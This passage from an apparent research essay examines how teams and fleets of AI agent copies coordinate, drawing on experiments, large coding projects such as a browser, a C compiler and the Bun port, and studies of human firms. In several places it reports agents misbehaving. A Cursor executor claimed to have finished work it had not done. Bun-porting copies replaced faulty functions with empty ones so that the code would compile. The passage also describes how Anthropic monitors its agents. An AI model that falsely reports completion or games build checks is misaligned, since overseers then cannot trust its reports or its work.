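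The best arrangement depended on who held which facts. On legal documents, teams that chose their own next speaker beat teams that wrote all at once by 3.9 points when everyone knew one of the necessary facts from the start, but lost by 9.8 points when the team included an extra member with no necessary fact. On financial documents, teams that spoke in a fixed order beat teams with a coordinator who questioned one member at a time. The lead was 17.8 points when each member held one fact and 31.4 points when one member held all the facts but one.

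The coordinator did worse in the second case partly because its questions were too narrow. A member with four facts might answer a question about one of them and leave out the other three. When the experimenters added the topics of the member's facts to the question and told the member to cover them all, most of the coordinator's extra disadvantage disappeared.

A directory of who knows what can help a group whose information is divided among its members. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, the coordinator saw a short description of each member's subject. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the members, the average score on 29 legal decisions fell from 77.6% to 46.9%. Every necessary fact came up in all 29 discussions with the correct descriptions, but in only 18 with the shuffled ones. Wrong descriptions are probably worse than none, so the experiment doesn't measure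 the value of having a directory. But it suggests that a group whose copies keep learning new things would need to keep its directory up to date.

Members with nothing useful to say can also do harm. In a test on 44 tax calculations, a few members held all the necessary facts and the rest held none. The members all wrote at once, and then a separate copy decided. When the members without facts had tax documents to read, success fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Deleting their messages before the final decision brought it back to 68.9%. The deciding copy had every fact it needed in both cases, but the extra messages misled or distracted it. The copies sharing a crane avoided this problem by reporting only if they needed the crane.

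### What training improved

Park and colleagues then trained a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision, so the training didn't directly reward good questions or helpful messages.

In one experiment, a coordinator and its team members were trained together on commercial contracts. Their average score on 36 contract questions rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator questioned every member in all 36 cases, up from 81% before training, and kept its questions to about 12 words. On 26 questions about merger agreements, which were not part of the training, it again questioned every member, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The small model may have been too weak to interpret merger agreements at all, in which case better questions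 wouldn't help.

Another experiment used financial documents to train a team without a coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. After training, the score rose from 21.9% to 41.1% on one set of company filings. On a separate set of questions for teams of four, it rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, although the training on that kind of document had used only teams of two or three. The share of discussions among these teams of four in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

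Park and colleagues tested whether the trained teams were bringing out more of the facts by having GPT-5.5 make the final decision from each transcript. GPT-5.5 scored 12.6 points higher with the trained teams' transcripts on the company filings, but did not do measurably better on the questions for teams of four. On those questions, more members of the trained teams spoke, but they did not reliably bring out more of the necessary facts, and part of their gain came from reaching a decision more often.

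Each result comes from one training run, and the gains on contracts were measured on the same 36 questions that Park and colleagues used to pick the best version of the model. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training can change how copies talk to each other than that it can make them perform as well as one copy that has all the information.

### Up to a hundred copies

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 copies on 30 tasks. Each copy received an equal share of the data, and every task depended on all of it. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one copy can collect a partial result from each of the others. In tasks such as computing a running total, each copy mainly needs results from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any copy may need data from any other. Every copy had to submit the complete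 answer, and the success rate is the share of copies that got it right.

For comparison, a single copy received all the data. The table shows success rates in per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Each cell gives the single copy's rate and then the team's.

| Copies in the team | Collecting results | Passing results to neighbours | Exchanging data with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
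| 2 | 97 and 82 | 90 and 62 | 80 and 41 |
| 10 | 77 and 51 | 73 and 22 | 60 and 9 |
| 50 | 33 and 18 | 30 and 6 | 27 and 0 |
| 100 | 20 and 10 | 13 and 5 | 10 and 0 |

Even two copies lost 15% to 49% of the single copy's success rate, depending on the kind of task. Fifty copies lost 46% on the simplest tasks and 80% to 100% on the others. The single copy's success rate is also lower in the table's rows for larger teams, because the total data grows with the team. Much of the drop in success from 2 copies to 50 therefore comes from the problems getting harder. The 80% loss is the difference between a 30% success rate for the single copy and 6% for the fifty copies.

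Liu and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in the records of about 300 runs, roughly half of which succeeded. In 112 runs, at least one copy submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In one case, a copy in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. In 90 runs, the copies submitted different answers. In 86 runs, a copy had received all the data and still got the answer wrong, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

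The 86 runs are good evidence that copies can have the information they need and still fail to combine it. But the copies could only exchange messages or files and submit answers. They couldn't run programs, such as a few lines of code to add up a list without mistakes. A bloc at work would presumably have ordinary software for sorting and arithmetic, so this part of the loss is weak evidence of how large a bloc can usefully grow.

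The copies could also have read much more information than they exchanged. Each share of the data averaged about 312 tokens, so all the shares in a team of 100 came to roughly 31,000 tokens, a quarter of what each copy could read at once. In a typical task, every copy could have sent its whole share to all the others. Each would then have had all the data, as the single copy did, but the single copy succeeded on only 10% to 20% of tasks of that size.

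### What a message has to contain

Chu and Shen tested small models on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer. They split communication into sufficiency (whether a type of message can carry enough information to settle the question), selection (whether the sender picks the relevant facts) and utilisation (whether the receiver draws the right conclusion from them).

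Their main example of insufficient messages resembles the pump and the hospital socket. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent. Whichever type the customer ordered, the first agent reports a 50% chance of a match, so its report tells the second agent nothing. The second agent's report also tells the first nothing, for the same reason. If either agent names its connector type instead, the other immediately knows whether the two match.

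Probabilities are enough in other cases. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and the sensors err independently. The agents also share an inspection report that is right 75% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent puts the chance of a fault at 87.5%, which is odds of 7 to 1. Averaging the three reports leaves it at 87.5%. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. The correct rule for *n* agents is

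joint odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ) / *o*ₛⁿ⁻¹

where each *o* is one agent's odds and *o*ₛ is the odds from the shared evidence alone, here 3 to 1. This gives 343/9, or about 38 to 1, a 97% chance of a fault. The rule recovers everything the agents know as long as their private readings are independent of each other once one knows whether the machine is faulty. In the connector example, the answer depends on how the two private facts fit together, so the rule fails.

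The experiments agreed with the theory. In a larger version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, exchanging probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and forwarding the specifications gave 60. The two Qwen models in the experiments calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the information they didn't share. In a further task, Chu and Shen varied how much information the probabilities left out. With the larger Qwen model, the measured loss was within 0.02 of the calculated loss in all nine versions, on a scale where always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

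An agent has trouble choosing what to send if it doesn't know what the receiver needs. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 1,024 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual can send a message, it must send on the order of a thousand bits for the other to answer reliably. If the other agent first sends the code, which takes 10 bits, the reply takes one. Chu and Shen tested this with smaller manuals and 64 tokens for messages. When the agent with the code asked first, 100 of 100 answers were correct, compared with 74 when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit.

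The advantage of asking disappeared when the sender used a compact code. A manual of 64 entries fitted into the 64 tokens, and both methods got every answer right. With 1,024 entries, the whole manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. The message was complete, so the model had failed to use information it had. When Chu and Shen let the model write eight times as much reasoning before answering, it got all 25 right.

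A bloc that chose its procedure by message length alone could end up using more computing. With 1,024 entries, messages averaged 28 tokens when agents asked first and about 244 with the compact manual. But asking first used about 42,600 tokens of computing in total, mostly for the agents' reasoning, and the compact manual used about 5,100.

Asking first also works only if the agents ask. A smaller model from Google's Gemma family failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 cases, so it did no better by asking than by sending entries blindly. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived.

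### Teams that don't follow their expert

A group may also overrule a member who knows the answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member on five standard tests. The teams mixed different models instead of using copies of one, and the "best member" was whichever model was right on each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

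| Test | Best single model | Team | Team that knows its expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The 41.1% is the relative gap between 28 and 47.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that test and three of the others, the teams scored only one or two points below the best single model, a difference that means little with 100 questions per test. They were clearly worse only on the mathematics problems. The last column is also an unfair target. If four members guess at random among ten options, there is a 34% chance that at least one is right, but nobody can tell which.

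Pappu and colleagues did use copies in some of their other experiments. Teams of four played games from group psychology, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. Some teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or of GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024, and others had two of each. One member received the experts' reasoning about the items, and the others either knew who it was or didn't. In the Moon game, the teams' errors were 79% larger than the informed member's when the others didn't know who that member was, and 82% larger when they did. The pattern was similar in teams of four copies and in mixed teams.

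The transcripts suggest that the uninformed members treated the informed one's opinion as one view among several and proposed compromises. Teams whose members compromised more did worse, and those whose members deferred more did better. Larger teams also lost more performance. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is, so the loss isn't inevitable in group work. They suspect that it comes from developers' efforts to make models agreeable, but they didn't test this.

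Copies that share a goal have no reason to protect their own opinions, and training might teach them to defer. But compromising also protected the teams against a saboteur. They did almost as well when one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to ruin the result. A bloc whose copies deferred to any member that claimed to know better could be easier to mislead, for example if a rival tampered with one copy's documents.

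### Matching choices without messages

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Suppose two copies must pick the same one of four meeting places. If each copy picks its favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they will match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. If both always pick the favourite, they will match every time, as long as their instructions are the same.

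SILO-BENCH comes close to testing whether identical copies will pick the same leader without consulting one another. Its instructions named no leader, although some suggested that the copies might choose one. In a task with 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly all messages went to Agent 0. Messages took one round to arrive, so each copy had to choose its first recipient before hearing from the others. Liu and colleagues counted messages over the whole run, so some of that traffic may reflect a later agreement. Still, the lowest number is an obvious choice, and copies with the same habits are likely to pick it.

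The same habits are a drawback when copies have to divide something between them, as with the unnumbered copies sharing a crane.

Without messages, copies also can't make good use of facts that only some of them know. Suppose two copies each send a lorry down one of two roads. Each day, either road is equally likely to be the faster one, and only copy A knows which it is. The trip is worth 10 if both take the faster road, 6 if both take the slower one, and nothing if they split up. If both always take the north road, they earn 8 on average. If A follows its information while B keeps to the north road, they earn 5, so A should ignore what it knows. A one-bit message from A would raise the average to 10. Even identical copies need this message, because B can't otherwise know which road is faster.

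### Losses that training can't remove

In TeamGym, training could in principle remove most of the 22.9 points lost by splitting the facts. Each member could copy its fact word for word into its message, and the deciding copy would read what the single copy reads. In the commercial contracts, the necessary facts averaged 116 tokens, so a 128-token message has room for a typical one. In the software repairs, they averaged about 3,600 tokens, so copying them would take much longer messages.

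Finding the facts takes far more reading than passing them on. For the financial decisions, the documents came to about 68,000 tokens and the necessary facts to about 1,700. If each copy could recognise which of its facts mattered, the deciding copy would need to read only about 2.5% of the material.

But members often can't recognise the necessary facts, because whether a fact matters may depend on what another member knows. An order's size seems irrelevant until someone finds the amendment about large orders. Asking questions helps, as it does with the manual, but each exchange adds a delay, and on some problems even unlimited questions can't greatly reduce the amount of data the copies must exchange. Suppose two copies each have a list of suspicious customers, drawn from the same million customers, and want to know whether any customer is on both lists. Computer scientists have proved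 that, in the worst case, any reliable procedure requires them to exchange an amount of data proportional to the total number of customers, however many questions they ask.

With a code as compact as Chu and Shen's, reading one list of a million yes-or-no entries would take about 240,000 tokens. Ordinary software could compare the lists in a fraction of a second, so the copies wouldn't need to read them if they knew to make this comparison.

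## Large fleets of copies at work

The copies in the controlled experiments worked on small jobs, such as an exam question or twenty short programming tasks. In 2026 several developers published accounts of running dozens or hundreds of agents on software projects too large to fit in one agent's context. Such projects suit large fleets because agents can learn much of what they need to know about each other's work by reading the code. Each agent usually edits its own copy of the files and then adds its changes to the common version, a step programmers call a commit. A program called Git records every commit and reports when two of them clash.

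### Twenty equals and one lock

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the agents all had equal status at first. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and wrote down its progress. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time while the others waited. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

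A queue for a lock is a sequential part of the job in Amdahl's sense, so if each agent holds the lock for a third of the time it spends on a task, twenty agents can do no more than the work of three. Some of Cursor's agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without acquiring it. More detailed instructions didn't help.

Cursor then let the agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. The agents waited less, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for a hard problem or for the project as a whole.

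### Planners who never meet the workers

Cursor tried several other designs, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The fleet could move no faster than its slowest worker, and it couldn't change the plan mid-round when an agent discovered a problem.

Cursor next dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan continuously. The executor now had to plan, do research, hand out tasks, check on the workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was finished. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself, and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once. Geanakoplos and Milgrom's theory of loyal managers with limited attention predicts this kind of trouble, and their remedy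 is to add managers.

Cursor's final design uses layers of planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. A planner whose part is too large gives a slice of it to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the code, and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a single report on its work, concerns and findings to the planner that requested the task.

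Subplanners limit how much any one agent has to read. If 500 workers are split evenly among ten subplanners and each worker writes a one-page report, each subplanner reads 50 pages and the root planner reads ten summaries.

Lin reports that the system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Cursor's engineer gave higher figures for the stable week, about 2,000 agents at once and, he believed, thousands of commits an hour. Even several hundred agents is many times the group size at which copies in an open discussion start to do worse. The obvious difference is that Cursor's workers read very little of each other's output.

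Cursor used different models for different roles. It found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. A group with a single set of weights could not choose a model for each role unless it kept several specialised versions.

### Leaving some of the code broken

In an earlier Cursor design, one integrator agent checked and combined all the workers' output. With hundreds of workers, work piled up at the integrator, so Cursor removed the role and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

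Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. When Cursor allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and according to Lin the number of errors stayed small and steady.

A simple model shows why strictness costs more in a larger fleet. Suppose the agents would make *c* commits an hour if nothing stopped them, a share *p* of commits breaks something, and each repair takes *r* hours, during which everybody waits. The fleet then makes

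*c* / (1 + *pcr*)

commits an hour. Let one commit in a hundred break something and each repair take six minutes, or 0.1 hours. A small fleet that could make 30 commits an hour loses only 3% of them. A fleet that could make 1,000 makes 500, and one that could make 10,000 makes about 909. No fleet, however large, can pass 1,000. If the agents keep working during repairs, the limit disappears, and a fleet making 1,000 commits an hour has on average one unrepaired error in its code.

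This works only if most agents don't depend on the broken part. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it completely before release. This puts a short sequential job at the end instead of a pause after each mistake.

Some delays came from hardware rather than information. Cursor ran each fleet on one large computer, and when hundreds of agents compiled the code (translated it into instructions a machine can run) at once, they overloaded the disk. In a later run, the browser was divided into many self-contained packages, so the agents spent far less time waiting for the compiler and the fleet worked several times as fast. Adding computers would also relieve a crowded disk, but it wouldn't have helped the overloaded executor.

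### Sixteen copies and a task that would not divide

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller fleet with no planner. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language. A copy claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to the shared project. If two copies claimed the same task, Git accepted one claim and forced the other copy to choose again. Apart from these claims, the copies could communicate only through the code and the notes they left in it.

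Carlini reports no jams like those that caused Cursor's group of twenty equal-status agents to fail. His fleet had a separate lock for each task, so copies with different tasks didn't wait for each other. Git enforced the locks, so the system didn't rely on each agent to remember them. The two groups also used different models, and nobody has tried both locking methods with the same model. Still, the two cases suggest that lock design mattered at least as much as the number of agents.

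The work divided easily while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each copy could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each copy tried to get a different small program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 copies hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

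Carlini got the copies making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly. Each copy had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the error was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the copy could narrow the search by giving more of them to GCC.

Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and the new compiler mistranslated ten of them. Copies that compiled every file with it would all run into the same failure first. A copy that used it for a random 100 files would have one faulty file on average, usually a different one from another copy's, and could find it in about seven tests by halving the set of suspect files each time. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and finding these among the 499,500 possible pairs took a further technique.

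The 16 copies had the same goal and access to the same code, and they kept repeating each other's work until Carlini found a way to divide the task. His fleet had no planning agent, which might have found the same method.

The copies also spent a significant amount of time getting oriented, because each of the nearly 2,000 sessions they ran over two weeks started with no knowledge of the earlier ones. They often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the project, so Carlini assigned one copy to merge the duplicates.

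The project used about $20,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile Linux for three types of processor. The compiler still relies on GCC for one step on one of them, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Automatic tests on every change made this less common but didn't stop it. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and thought it looked like "a competent textbook implementation".

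### Sixty-four copies porting one program

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. For much of the work, he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

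Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand tasks to copies and pass the results to other copies for review. At most four ran at once, with 16 copies each, for a peak of about 64 copies. One workflow translated the files, later ones fixed compiler errors, and others worked through the failing tests. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and had Claude change a loop when something went wrong.

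The first attempt to translate everything broke down after about two minutes, with all the copies working in one shared folder. One copy ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, another ran the command that restores them, and a copy then ran one that discards them. Giving every copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and set up four folders with 16 copies in each. Later, a single slow search could hold up every copy's disk reads and writes for minutes.

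The first full compile of the translated code produced about 16,000 Rust compiler errors. The workflow sorted them by package and divided them among 16 groups of four copies. In each group, one copy fixed errors, two looked for faults in its work, and one applied their corrections, so only a quarter of the fleet was writing initial fixes at any moment. The project averaged about 25 commits an hour over its 11 days, compared with 695 in its busiest hour, so the fleet rarely worked near its top speed.

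The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning. Sumner's explanation is that whoever writes code, including Claude, is biased towards getting it accepted. If he is right, a group of copies benefits when its members don't see all of each other's reasoning, because a reviewer who had followed the author's reasoning would be more likely to repeat its mistakes. The reviewers did find serious bugs, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice.

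The copies also missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One such line both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the step no longer happened. The copy of Claude that wrote the line and the two that reviewed it all missed the problem. This fits Hadfield and Koh's warning about correlated mistakes, though human reviewers could easily have missed it too, and 19 faults is a small number for a million lines of new code.

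By 14 May 2026 the new version passed all the tests on all six types of system. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Willison (2026) checked his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and found a Bun version number that had not yet been publicly released, which supports Sumner's statement that the port was already in everyday use.

Bun was unusually easy to divide. Each of its 1,448 files had an original to imitate, and Sumner chose to keep the old structure, so copies working on neighbouring files could usually predict each other's output. The tests, which contain more than a million checks, also existed already. People had therefore done much of the coordination earlier, when they designed the original program.

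### Who did the coordinating

In all three projects, people arranged part of the work that a single effective actor would have to arrange for itself.

| Project | Agents at once | What people supplied | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Several hundred in most runs | The goal, the roles and the rules for reporting | How to split the project into tasks |
| C compiler | 16 | The tests, the locks and the method for dividing the kernel | Which open task to take next |
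| Bun | About 64 at the peak | The order of the stages, the loops and corrections to them | How to translate each file and fix each error |

Cursor's agents did the most without human help, but only after people had tried and discarded several ways of organising them. Agents that share a goal don't automatically know how to organise themselves. People may not have to work this out for them in future, since a model could learn which arrangements work and every copy would then know them.

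None of the three developers repeated a job with fewer agents and the same amount of computing, the comparison Kim and colleagues made on small tasks. Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of the browser and declared success too early, but he also changed models and software before arriving at the final design. He reports that the fleet's token output grows in proportion to its size, but token output doesn't measure how much of the work is useful. He also says Cursor never meant the browser for outside use. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year, and Carlini thinks his compiler would have cost him far more to write himself. Both estimates compare the fleet with people, so they don't show whether 64 copies did better than 16 would have, or 16 better than four.

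The developers also have a commercial interest, since Cursor sells coding agents and Anthropic sells Claude. They are fairly open about their failures, and the code for both the browser and the compiler is public. But a company whose fleet produced nothing has little reason to write about it, so these accounts are better evidence that such fleets can succeed than of how often they do.

### Running at once and acting as one

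Anthropic runs far more agents. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how AI companies use AI to build AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives the same figure.

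It is unclear from the number alone how many of these agents were working on the same thing. If they worked in fleets the size of Sumner's, there would be about 470 fleets, but many of the agents may have been working alone for a single employee. Anthropic rates 26% of its AI research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It found no area in which Claude worked without people. The 30,000 agents are therefore evidence of how many copies one company can keep busy. They may all share the same goals, but nothing published so far indicates that they follow one plan.

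Anthropic also uses computing power to monitor its agents. One system examines every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system looks for problems afterwards, including behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and passes about 50 cases a week to people. The company monitors its agents because it is uncertain about what they will do, so it would still need these systems even if the agents coordinated perfectly with each other.

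In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied OpenAI's agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Willison reports that they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined one course of action.

Whether a fleet counts as a single effective actor also depends on how it revises its plan. In Sumner's fleet, revisions went through him. At one stage he wanted every package to compile, and copies achieved this by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He added one rule for the reviewing copies, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Because the copies all followed the same instructions, one correction reached every copy, but the fleet had to wait for a person to notice the problem. Bad instructions spread just as widely. The agents building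 Cursor's first browser followed their instructions and produced a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. They also spent time on obscure features because the instructions hadn't ranked features by priority.

Cursor's final design can revise its plans without a person, but only after a delay. A worker that discovers a problem reports it only when its task is done. Its planner can then change the tasks it gives out next, but workers that have already started continue as before. If tasks take an hour each and start at different times, those workers keep using the old assumption for another half an hour on average, and some for nearly the whole hour. The fleet could therefore coordinate on a question that stays open for days, such as how to structure the browser, but its several hundred agents would react separately to anything that changed within the hour.

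## What human firms and ant colonies show

Firms have coordinated hundreds of thousands of people at a time for more than a century, so economists have far more data on them than on fleets of AI agents. The data are hard to apply to copies because value-difference costs and information costs usually rise together as a firm grows. An outsider who sees a misleading report can rarely tell whether its writer was hiding something or only left out a detail. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on scale diseconomies repeats four reasons Williamson gave for the weaknesses of large firms. Senior managers answer less to shareholders and may resist paying large bonuses to people below them, but copies would have neither problem. Employees also struggle to see the purpose of what the firm does, and each layer of managers distorts the information it passes on. Copies might share these last two problems to some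 extent.

A comparison of large and small firms therefore measures the two kinds of cost together. It also doesn't clearly show that large firms do worse. Despite the profit figures that Hanson relied on, larger firms tend to produce more per worker. Eric Bartelsman, John Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta reported in 2013 that output per worker in the average American manufacturing industry was about 50% higher than it would be if firm size were unrelated to productivity. In Central and Eastern European countries that had just left central planning, size and productivity were almost unrelated. This suggests that larger firms are more productive because competition lets productive firms grow, rather than because growth makes them productive.

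Hanson could still be right that the very largest firms are too big. A firm whose 10,000 workers produce 120 each is more productive than a rival whose 100 workers produce 80 each, but it might have produced 125 per worker if it had stopped growing at 5,000 workers. Technologies that lower one cost at a time give better evidence about what would happen among copies of an AI.

### Looking things up and asking the boss

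Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied two changes that people often treat as one. Databases make it easier for an employee to find an answer, while networks make it easier to ask someone else. Their theory, which builds on earlier work by Luis Garicano, predicts that the two changes move decisions in opposite directions.

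In the theory, workers meet problems, some common and some rare. Each worker learns to solve the commonest ones and passes the rest to a manager who can solve them all. Nobody cheats or shirks, so the theory could describe copies as well as people. If a worker learns a share *z* of all the types of problem, the firm's cost per worker, apart from wages, is

*az* + *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))*m*

where *a* is the cost of learning every type, *F*(*z*) is the share of problems the worker can then solve, *h* is the share of a manager's time that one worker would take up by asking about everything, and *m* is the cost of a manager.

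The table shows the cheapest arrangement in four made-up cases. All four assume that the most common half of problem types accounts for 75% of all problems, with *F*(*z*) = 2*z* − *z*², and that a manager costs 1.

| Case | Cost of learning (*a*) | Cost of asking (*h*) | Problems solved by the worker | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% | 20 |
| Asking gets cheaper | 0.2 | 0.125 | 36% | 12.5 |
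| Learning gets cheaper | 0.1 | 0.2 | 94% | 80 |
| Both costs halve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% | 40 |

Managers make more of the decisions when workers can ask them questions more easily, and workers make more when they can learn more easily. If asking and learning both take half as much effort, workers decide as much as before, and each manager can direct twice as many of them. Copying a trained model passes on its general skills with almost no extra effort, which favours letting each copy decide for itself, but fast messages favour asking a central manager. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether a group of copies would be centralised until someone measures whether the effort of asking or of learning has fallen further.

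Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers matched the answers to a marketing company's records of the software and networks each firm used.

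The main information tool was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which puts a firm's data on inventory, orders, production and finance into one system. If a fire closes a filter supplier, the manager of an exhaust factory can use ERP to see which orders are most urgent and assign the remaining filters to them without consulting anyone. The main communication tool was the intranet, a private network that connects a firm's sites.

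With other differences between firms held constant, plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more freedom in firms with ERP and 0.19 standard deviations less in firms with intranets. A standard deviation measures how much the plants typically differ from each other. Both effects are modest. Raising the use of ERP by 20 percentage points would go with an increase of only about 0.04 standard deviations, though Bloom and colleagues consider this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% rise in the share of staff with degrees.

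The pattern was similar on the factory floor. Where firms used computer-aided design and manufacturing, workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to control their own pace and tasks, and plant managers had about 28% more people reporting directly to them. Only about 3% of the sample used these tools, so the estimates depend on few firms. Workers at firms with intranets had less freedom, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

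Firms choose their software, so the firms that bought ERP may already have been decentralised. To account for this, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest seller of ERP, is based. Firms nearer to Walldorf adopted ERP more often, and distance did not predict their size, skills or use of intranets. With this method, the estimated effect of ERP rose to 1.9 standard deviations, about ten times the original figure, in a sample of only 161 firms. If that were right, installing ERP would move an average plant manager into the most independent 3%. A similar method for intranets, which used differences between countries in the price of leased lines, gave an effect of −2.8. These estimates support the direction of the effects, but they are implausibly large.

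Intranets may also have lowered a value-difference cost, because a head office that can easily talk to a plant can also check on its manager. Controlling for managers' bonuses left the results almost unchanged, but the researchers call this a crude test. The ERP result is harder to explain by monitoring. ERP lets headquarters see more of what a plant is doing, so if monitoring were the main reason for the changes, ERP should have moved decisions to headquarters as well.

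The results don't fit another possible explanation, that both tools help plants coordinate directly with each other and need headquarters less. Under that explanation, intranets would have increased plant managers' freedom, but they were associated with less of it. The results were also similar where coordination should matter more, such as in multinationals, firms that operate in several industries, and plants away from headquarters.

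### Two kinds of computer in American trucks

The effects of monitoring and coordination are easier to separate in trucking. Between 1987 and 1997, American firms installed two types of computer in their trucks. Trip recorders store a truck's speed, stops and engine data until the driver returns. Firms can use this data to check on drivers, but it arrives too late to help a dispatcher plan the next load. Electronic vehicle management systems record the same data but also report the truck's location and carry messages while it is on the road. The difference between the two computers' effects therefore measures the effect of better dispatch.

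Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied how on-board computers affected whether companies moved goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. They used government surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 covering about 72,000 tractor-trailers. Because the surveys didn't follow individual trucks, Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, product, trailer and length of haul, and compared the changes in 2,773 groups. Almost no trucks had the computers in 1987, and 34% had them by 1997.

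In groups where the use of trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more, the share of trucks owned by the companies whose goods they carried rose by about 2 points more. When 20% of trucks moved from trip recorders to the more advanced systems, the share run by hired carriers rose by 3 points. Baker and Hubbard conclude that information technology made trucking firms both larger and smaller, because better monitoring led to more integration and better dispatch led to less.

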